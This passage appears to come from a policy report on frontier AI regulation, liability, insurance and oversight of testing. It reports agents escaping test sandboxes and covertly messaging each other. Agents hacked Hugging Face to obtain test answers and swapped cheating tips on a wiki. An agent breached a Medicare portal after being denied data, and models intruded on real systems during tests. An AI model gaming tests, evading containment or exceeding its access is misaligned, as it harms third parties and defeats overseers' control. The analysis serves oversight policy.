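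Other senators were negotiating a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might get the power to request proof that developers were taking such steps. The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked Mark Warner's bill for mandatory review of frontier models. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) says Warner will try again.

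Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises it. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. A judge in Washington could then halt the model, but only if the risk was imminent and catastrophic, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

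| Proposal | What would stop a release | Who decides | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, 2023 | Lack of a licence | A regulator | The developer shows that it meets the standards |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | A finding that the model is unsafe | The federal government | The developer shows, on request, that it takes reasonable steps |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | A judge | The government shows that the risk exists |
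| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | An unacceptable risk | The government | The developer supplies risk assessments, which outsiders test |

The figures in Anthropic's draft match those in the state laws. California uses them to define which risks a company must assess and describe, whereas the draft used them to limit when the government could act, and added the word "imminent". In the earlier example, the public would have been better off without a model that had a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. But a judge could reasonably find that the damage was not imminent, given a 1 per cent chance, no known attacker and no date.

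Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim also argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. This is plausible if the draft would replace existing powers. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models within days of their release, without first having to prove an imminent catastrophe in court.

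Anthropic told Politico that its leaked draft AI safety bill contained "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the part that would override state laws after safety advocates reacted angrily. In December, Amodei conceded that the clause on state laws was too broad and that the company should not have presented the draft in a form that looked like a complete bill (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*, 2026).

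The outline Amodei published in November goes further than the draft. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would give evaluators much the same access as employees. It would also make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is far longer than the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. Federal rules would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. A bill based on the outline would still have to define "unacceptable" and settle what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

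On 8 December California legislators introduced SB 27, which would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. The bill would cap the share of computing power these companies can use for that research and make them wait before using a new model to automate it. This summary comes from *Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. Both rules would slow the arrival of new capabilities without requiring an official to judge any particular release.

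### Objections to requiring permission

Critics of licensing often warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A licence application that costs $20 million, for example, would take 0.2 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion a year and 20 per cent from one that earns $100 million. Altman's support for licensing in 2023 made people suspicious for this reason, and Amodei's November proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

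Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring a licence only for the most capable models and paying for the review out of fees that rise with revenue. They should not base exemptions on revenue alone, because a small company can also publish dangerous weights. Capture can produce weak rules as well as rules that keep competitors out. Anthropic wrote a draft that would have limited the government's power over the company, and the public saw it only because somebody leaked it. Companies can influence the rules even without a licensing law, and at present they write most of them. Publishing the reasons for each decision and limiting officials' moves to jobs at the companies they supervise would help with both kinds of capture.

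A second worry is that regulators would be slow or would not understand the technology. Suppose an office can review one model a month and receives 18 applications in a year. Six will still be waiting at the end of the year, so a company that applies then will wait six months for its review to start. Hospitals that want to use a new model to find flaws in their own security will also have to wait. AISI's work shows that a government can hire capable testers, but it does not show that an office could make binding decisions on every frontier model on time.

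A legal deadline for the review would limit the delay, but the law would have to specify what happens when the deadline passes. Automatic approval would reward a company for submitting a complicated application to an overworked office, while officials would have little reason to hurry if the release stayed blocked. A reasonable compromise would allow only a restricted release, such as hosted access for vetted defenders, until the review is finished. Defenders could use the model in the meantime, and the developer could still withdraw it if the review went badly.

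The hardest objection is that an American licence would not stop a Chinese company from publishing equally capable weights. New York's Act applies to any covered model that a company deploys or operates in the state, and the EU's applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, but neither can keep a determined user from downloading weights from abroad. AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A 60-day review would use up half of a four-month lead, while a six-month review would use up all of it, and the public would still be exposed to the foreign model.

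This argument is strong against a slow review of every model but much weaker against a quick review of the most capable ones. A capability first becomes available when the leading company releases it, so reviewing that company's model can delay the start of the exposed period even if rivals are only a few months behind. The delay helps only if defenders learn early what is coming. A licensing law would therefore do more for hospitals if it required the developer to warn the makers of vulnerable software when it applied for a licence, rather than leaving those makers to find out when the licence was granted.

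## Liability and insurance

Without a licensing law, American courts mostly judge a release afterward, when an injured person sues the developer. Unlike METR and the White House Accord's auditors, a court can force a company to hand over documents, make its managers testify under oath and order it to pay damages. But someone has to bring the case and prove how the release led to the injury, which often involves what a stranger did on their own computer.

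### What an injured person must prove

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital and lock its records, and a patient dies because the doctors cannot see a warning about an allergy. The patient's family could sue the developer on three main grounds. (The rules described here are American and vary by state.)

| Ground | What the family must prove | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
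| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the death | No settled standard of care exists for frontier models |
| Product liability | The model is a product, it was defective when it left the developer, and the defect caused the death | Courts disagree about whether software is a product, and users can alter a model |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Releasing the model was such an activity, and it caused the death | Courts have mostly kept this category for things like blasting |

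In negligence cases, courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If a $2 million filter would have cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it would have saved $5 million on average, so leaving it out was careless. But courts rarely ask whether the whole activity was worth its risks. A developer that takes every sensible precaution and then releases a model that is still too dangerous will probably owe nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would be liable for the harm the model caused, because victims do not have to prove carelessness.

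In many states, a product's design is defective if the maker could reasonably have used a safer one. The family might point to a competitor whose filters block the requests this criminal made.

On any of these grounds, the developer will blame the criminal. A deliberate crime can break the legal link between a company's conduct and an injury, but usually not if the company should have foreseen the crime. AI developers have been predicting AI-assisted hacking for years. The developer can also argue that the criminal would have done the same damage with another model. Courts do not always accept this argument, but it is more plausible when several similar models are available.

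A claim can also fail because the chance that the release caused a particular attack is too low. Suppose criminals carried out 100 such attacks a year before the release and 140 after it, and nobody can tell which 40 the model made possible. In a civil court, each victim must show that the release more likely than not made the difference. The chance for any one victim is 40 in 140, or 29 per cent, so all 140 lose and the developer pays nothing. If attacks had risen to 250, the chance would be 60 per cent, and the developer could owe damages to all 250 victims, including the 100 whom criminals would have attacked anyway.

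If the criminal removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, the developer can argue that it released a safe product and somebody else made it dangerous. The family can answer that people routinely strip safeguards from open models, so the developer should have planned for it. If the model did something nobody predicted, a negligence claim may fail, because negligence generally covers only the kinds of harm a careful company would have foreseen.

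The developer usually holds the best evidence. Anthropic keeps records of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, so if a family takes three months to find a lawyer, the relevant records may be gone unless somebody has preserved them. With open weights, the developer has no such records. A court can order a company to disclose its test results, but the family must first know enough to write a complaint that a judge will not dismiss.

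### The suits over Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. LASST is not seeking compensation for a group of victims, although *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the suit a class action. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, and LASST claims the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack.

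In its suit against OpenAI, LASST relies on a California computer crime law that applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" enters a system or causes someone else to. OpenAI could say that it did not know what its agents were doing. A second California law, in force since January 2026, limits that defence. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes it as barring the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and LASST must still prove knowledge. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

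California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without adequate containment or oversight. The complaint cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered attacks as evidence, and accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

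Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which means unreasonable interference with something the public shares, and misled the public about testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted each of those incidents, the penalty would be more than $200,000. If it counted a million misled customers instead, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

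A third suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), goes further. Four non-profits ask for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, arguing that none of the companies can reliably control its systems. They quote the companies' leaders on the danger of extinction.

All three suits are recent, and a final judgment could take years. They also concern testing more than release, so even a victory would not settle whether developers must pay when a third party misuses a model they have released.

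### Chatbots and the people who trust them

The chatbot lawsuits concern products that had already been released. In the best-known early case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the app's design go ahead. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle that case and several others, so no appeals court ruled on whether the design claims could proceed.

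Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for negligence and defective design. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in part that Raine had misused the product in violation of its terms. The case again raises the problem of causation through a user, but here the user is also the victim.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted 13 new complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October. One was a proposed class action over children's data. Four were brought by individuals represented by Tech Justice Law and its partners, a group of lawyers that had already filed a dozen suits. California's courts have combined many of the earlier suits into a coordinated proceeding, and Tech Justice Law expects the new ones to be added.

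The other eight came from state attorneys general, and Florida had brought a similar case in June. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and failures to discourage suicide, but their main charge is that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe. A state that proves deception may not have to show that the chatbot caused any particular death. This charge also covers accidental misuse, which the new state laws on frontier models leave out. But a company can reduce its legal risk by making fewer promises about safety, without making its product safer.

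### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to win such a case. Member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on the maker's own servers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied non-commercially.

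The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

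Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control takes on the maker's liability for the modified version. A business that retrains an open model and sells the result could therefore be liable, but an anonymous person who strips the safeguards and posts a copy will be hard to find. A maker can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

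In the hospital example, the family could claim for the death, but the hospital could not claim for its own losses, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for work. The court would also have to decide whether a model that competently follows a criminal's instructions is defective, so the law is much better suited to cases such as a chatbot recommending a fatal dose.

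A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier, including those brought by businesses. It would have let courts presume that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI did, and order disclosure about high-risk systems. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses that want to sue a developer for negligence must therefore rely on each member state's ordinary law.

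### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that the company could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was uncertain which laws would apply, Duball reported in September 2026. The company was also unsure how far its contracts would protect it when agents cause harm while acting for users, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

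Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warnings that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" and that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of insurers, "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot later claim they were not warned, so these passages are not a forecast. A victim's lawyer could still use them as evidence that Anthropic foresaw the danger.

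A company cannot pay more than it has. If a firm worth $100 billion causes a loss of $500 billion, it can pay at most a fifth, and the victims bear the rest. If the victims have a 30 per cent chance of winning in court, the firm's expected payment is $30 billion, or 6 per cent of the damage, so s in the earlier release inequality is 0.06.

The limit also distorts which precautions a company chooses. Suppose an emergency shut-off would reduce the damage from $500 billion to $150 billion in a disaster. It would save the public $350 billion, but the company would go bankrupt either way, so fear of lawsuits gives it no reason to pay for the shut-off.

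*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, about a quarter of what the imagined disaster would cost. The company had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so in a bankruptcy the victims might have to share what was left with its suppliers.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. The damages would reflect losses for which nobody could collect compensation after a catastrophe, so companies would pay for the risk before a disaster happens.

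Suppose a release has a 10 per cent chance of causing a near miss that does $100 million of damage, and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the $500 billion disaster. The firm can pay $100 billion, so $400 billion of the disaster's damage would go unpaid.

expected unpaid loss = 0.001 × $400bn = $400 million

punitive damages per near miss = $400 million ÷ 0.1 = $4 billion

Under Weil's proposal, a firm would expect to pay for the whole risk of a disaster, even though it could never pay for the disaster itself. Juries usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would drop that condition and also treat the training and release of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

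The proposal depends on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows. At 0.01 per cent, the right award would be $400 million, and at 1 per cent it would be $40 billion. Expert witnesses could disagree about the probability by more than a factor of 100. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual damages will rarely be constitutional, and the award in this example is 40 times the actual damages. Congress or a state could pass a law to support larger awards but could not remove the constitutional limit.

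A company might also learn to prevent near misses without reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore make the awards largest where the precautions that prevent the small harm also prevent the large one. Better containment of test agents is probably one such precaution. The LASST suit could not produce such an award, because American courts generally grant punitive damages only on top of actual damages, and LASST seeks no actual damages. Hugging Face could bring a more suitable case.

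### What insurers cover and exclude

Weil also supports compulsory liability insurance, as most countries require for cars. An insurer that might have to pay $10 billion has good reason to inspect the developer before covering it. If the insurer estimates a 1 per cent chance of such a claim each year, it must charge at least $100 million a year. If an audit shows that better monitoring would halve that chance, the premium can fall by $50 million, which gives the developer a reason to improve its monitoring this year.

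By early 2026, insurers had started moving to exclude AI from their cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm from generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. A hospital's own cyber policy may also have gaps, because Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies since 2023 to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country.

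Some insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla offers policies, backed by Lloyd's underwriters, for losses caused by an AI tool's mistakes. These policies mainly suit businesses that use AI. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for its own AI risks, though another source put the figure lower. Even the higher figure would cover only 0.06 per cent of a $500 billion loss.

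Insurers' caution is reasonable, because one fault in a popular model can hurt many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, and the chance of more than twenty is under 0.2 per cent. If the losses all come from one shared weakness, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of receiving 1,000 claims at once, for $10 billion. The average yearly cost is $100 million in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer.

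Compulsory insurance could also favor insurers that underestimate the danger. With no past disasters to learn from, insurers will make very different estimates, and developers will tend to choose the insurer with the lowest one. Regulators would have to check insurers' reserves and inspection methods.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear power had this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover a major accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes, up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond it. After an extraordinary accident, victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless.

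Cristian Trout proposed a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Frontier developers alone would be liable for the most serious incidents, up to a limit and without proof of fault, and would have to carry insurance for that liability. These incidents would include events that could easily have caused a catastrophe but did not.

If five developers each had to contribute up to $40 billion after a disaster that any of them caused, victims could collect up to $200 billion, twice what the single firm in the earlier example could pay. Each developer would also have a reason to care about its competitors' safety. American nuclear operators set up a joint inspection body in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, though shared liability was not their only reason.

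The liability limit has the same weakness as bankruptcy, because developers gain nothing from preventing damage above it. The state also gives them free insurance unless it charges for covering that damage. If it covers the remaining $300 billion and the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent a year, a fair fee would be $300 million a year. Investigators can easily tell which reactor leaked, but an AI attacker may use an open model whose developer is abroad and has paid nothing into the pool.

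### Too late, or too harsh

Liability can support a check before release but is a poor substitute for one, because damages cannot bring back a patient who has died or recall open weights. Supporters of liability argue that a company will be careful in advance if it expects to pay later, which is true of a large company with much to lose, but the incentive weakens when payment is years away. A manager who discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year will treat a $1 billion judgment seven years away as a cost of about $510 million today. A start-up that may not exist in seven years will worry even less. Courts can act sooner by granting an injunction, but a plaintiff usually has to show that serious harm is likely, which is difficult before anyone has used the model.

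The opposite complaint is that liability will keep useful models off the market, as it did in the earlier hypothetical where the company bore the whole loss. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove most American makers of the whooping cough vaccine to stop producing it. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A similar fund might suit AI medical advisers, which could help many patients but occasionally harm some. It would not suit a model that can help with a biological attack, because society may prefer that the developer not release it.

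Lawsuits can also make companies less candid. Bonta and the four non-profits both used the defendants' own warnings against them. To avoid creating such evidence, managers may write vaguer risk reports or give evaluators less access. Courts could counter this by treating a warning that the company acted on as evidence of care. Under the EU's new rules, at least, a company that refuses to hand over its test results risks losing the case for that reason.

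## Harm from testing and internal use

OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so nobody had to decide whether releasing it was safe. In two other cases in 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. In all three cases, the companies were testing the models or using them internally.

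Developers can have a good reason to run a model without some of its safeguards. To learn how well it can hack, they have to switch off the ones that would make it refuse. The safeguards may therefore be at their weakest when a company is testing its newest model. If the test environment fails to contain that model, people outside the company are exposed to a more dangerous system than any customer would get.

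### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a speedy rollout of that model a week after the company admitted its role.

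The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had meant them to work alone and offline, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

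OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most of the agents already had the answer by cheating, so the break-in did not raise their scores. They carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer.

Two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, 杨 (2026) relays the two employees' claim that OpenAI added no further controls. OpenAI says it takes every such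 concern seriously. If the employees are right, release dates affect how carefully a company runs its tests, even tests of models that will never reach a customer.

OpenAI also missed several later warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What staff could see | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The managers who handled the July outage did not know how much this mattered |
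| 27 June | A monitoring alert, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | An outage that the agents had caused | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its tests |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly admitted its role on 21 July, ten days after its agents got into the production servers.

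That was quick, but the first account was incomplete. OpenAI's detailed timeline, published on 26 August, included nothing involving Hugging Face before July. Three weeks later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts there and probed the site as early as May.

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, delayed some training and held back its next model, Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that fifteen states told the company to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. The lawsuits followed in the autumn. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that AI safety experts had suggested in July that the models might have crossed one of OpenAI's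 own red lines. OpenAI's public decision about the Critical threshold came in August and concerned Astra, which it did plan to release.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach began when an agent was researching medical spending, not during a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government gave to parliament. On 19 June the agent, an internal one without the usual public safeguards, failed to get private data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved some non-public data. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this data was believed to include no personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

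The prime minister's office found out 92 days later. The delay had three parts, each with a different remedy.

| Stage | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Monitoring agents while they work |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | At least 29 days | A duty to tell victims promptly |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | An emergency contact that somebody watches |

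OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. It reported the breach by email to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. Until then, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber defence and intelligence agency, had published a notice about the Hugging Face attack. The Australian breach was five weeks old by then, and the government did not learn of it for another seven weeks.

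Albanese revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman about the delay. Hollingworth (2026) adds in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. The government has since set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and begun planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Claude in tests with a live connection

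Anthropic found its first cases when it searched 141,006 records of its own security tests after OpenAI's announcement in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

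Six of the runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 random records would have had a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, so occasional spot checks would probably have missed the problem.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models included Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that the tests took place before deployment. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, about seven weeks before it disclosed the incidents, so it decided to release the model without knowing that it had broken into a real organisation.

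By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident. The company judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but saw no attempt to hide what they had done. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Separately, Britain's AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during an AISI test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A rule about safe testing would have to cover government testers as well as developers.

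| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Four Claude incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release status | Internal research model, with a smaller part for GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal agent | Models in tests before deployment, one of them purely internal |
| Who noticed? | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI, in a later review | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Who answers? | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, though its partner shared in the mistake |
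| To whom? | Hugging Face and the public, then state attorneys general and courts | Services Australia, then the prime minister | The public, and METR by agreement |
| Before release or after it? | The main model had no release; OpenAI explained itself 10 days after the break-in | No release; OpenAI sent its email after 83 days | After Mythos 5's release, and three to four months after the first incident |
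| With what consequence? | Delayed training and release, a subpoena and lawsuits | A public rebuke, a government review and planned legislation | Changes to its tests and an outside investigation |

### What rules triggered by release leave out

Laws that apply only after a model's release give officials no natural occasion to ask about harm from testing and internal use. The Next Web points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company has put a model on the market, so it may not cover the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. The American state laws do not depend on a sale in the same way, but most of their reporting duties begin only when somebody is hurt. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, as saying that the transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually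 cover these events".

Johnston was commenting on another case, in which OpenAI agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki for about two months to swap tips on cheating in tests, making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The European Commission had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. Congressman Pat Ryan said OpenAI had refused to tell him and a colleague whether there were other cases like Hugging Face. In a statement quoted by CTech, OpenAI said the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. It promised to publish a voluntary one.

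Legislators could start the duties earlier, when a company first uses a capable model internally with its safeguards lowered. Before that, the company would have to show that it had tested the barriers, that a monitor was running and that somebody on duty could stop the test. This would be a better trigger than the start of training a large model, which officials can check fairly easily from the amount of computing involved. The research model at OpenAI was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so size alone would not have marked it out as unusual. It was dangerous because it combined strong hacking skills, reduced safeguards and a route to the internet.

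A second trigger could be an escape that has not yet hurt anyone. The first unintended internet access in OpenAI's timeline came on 26 May, 45 days before the agents began sharing Hugging Face passwords. A duty to stop and investigate at that point might well have prevented the attack. The rule would need a threshold that excludes minor violations. If one run in a million broke a minor restriction, two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports, and officials would struggle to find the few that mattered. Reaching an outside network without permission is clear enough to serve as the threshold.

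### Early warning of dangerous capabilities

In an early-warning scheme, a developer tells the government what a model can do before anyone has caused harm with it, whereas an incident report describes what a model has already done. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a central coordinator that would receive evidence from developers and other testers, then pass the important reports to people who can prepare defences. Reporting could be voluntary, mandatory or a mixture.

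Such a scheme would deal with the problem in the hospital example that only the developer knows about the danger on day 0. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI warned that other models, including open ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities". If open models trail by the usual four to seven months at hacking, anyone could download a model with that level of ability between about November 2026 and February 2027. A warning in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw the escapes, would have given defenders about eight more weeks than the July announcement did.

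A warning would have helped only if OpenAI had understood what its staff were seeing and the warning had specified which kinds of systems to fix first. The choice of coordinator also matters, because an intelligence agency might prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw for its own use. An agency whose only job is defence would have less reason to withhold a warning.

### Investigating an AI accident

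After an incident, investigators need detailed records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that agents need their own kind of investigation because much depends on the tools an agent could use, and because its written reasoning can reveal a cause that its actions do not. In one test, an agent's reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping the checks on its code.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Investigators would need these records, but publishing them in full could teach attackers the agents' methods. Companies would also have to keep them for long enough. A legal minimum of 30 days would have been too short for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found up to 54 days later, and for Anthropic's April incident, which Anthropic found after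 about three months. Agents' written reasoning may also become less useful. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

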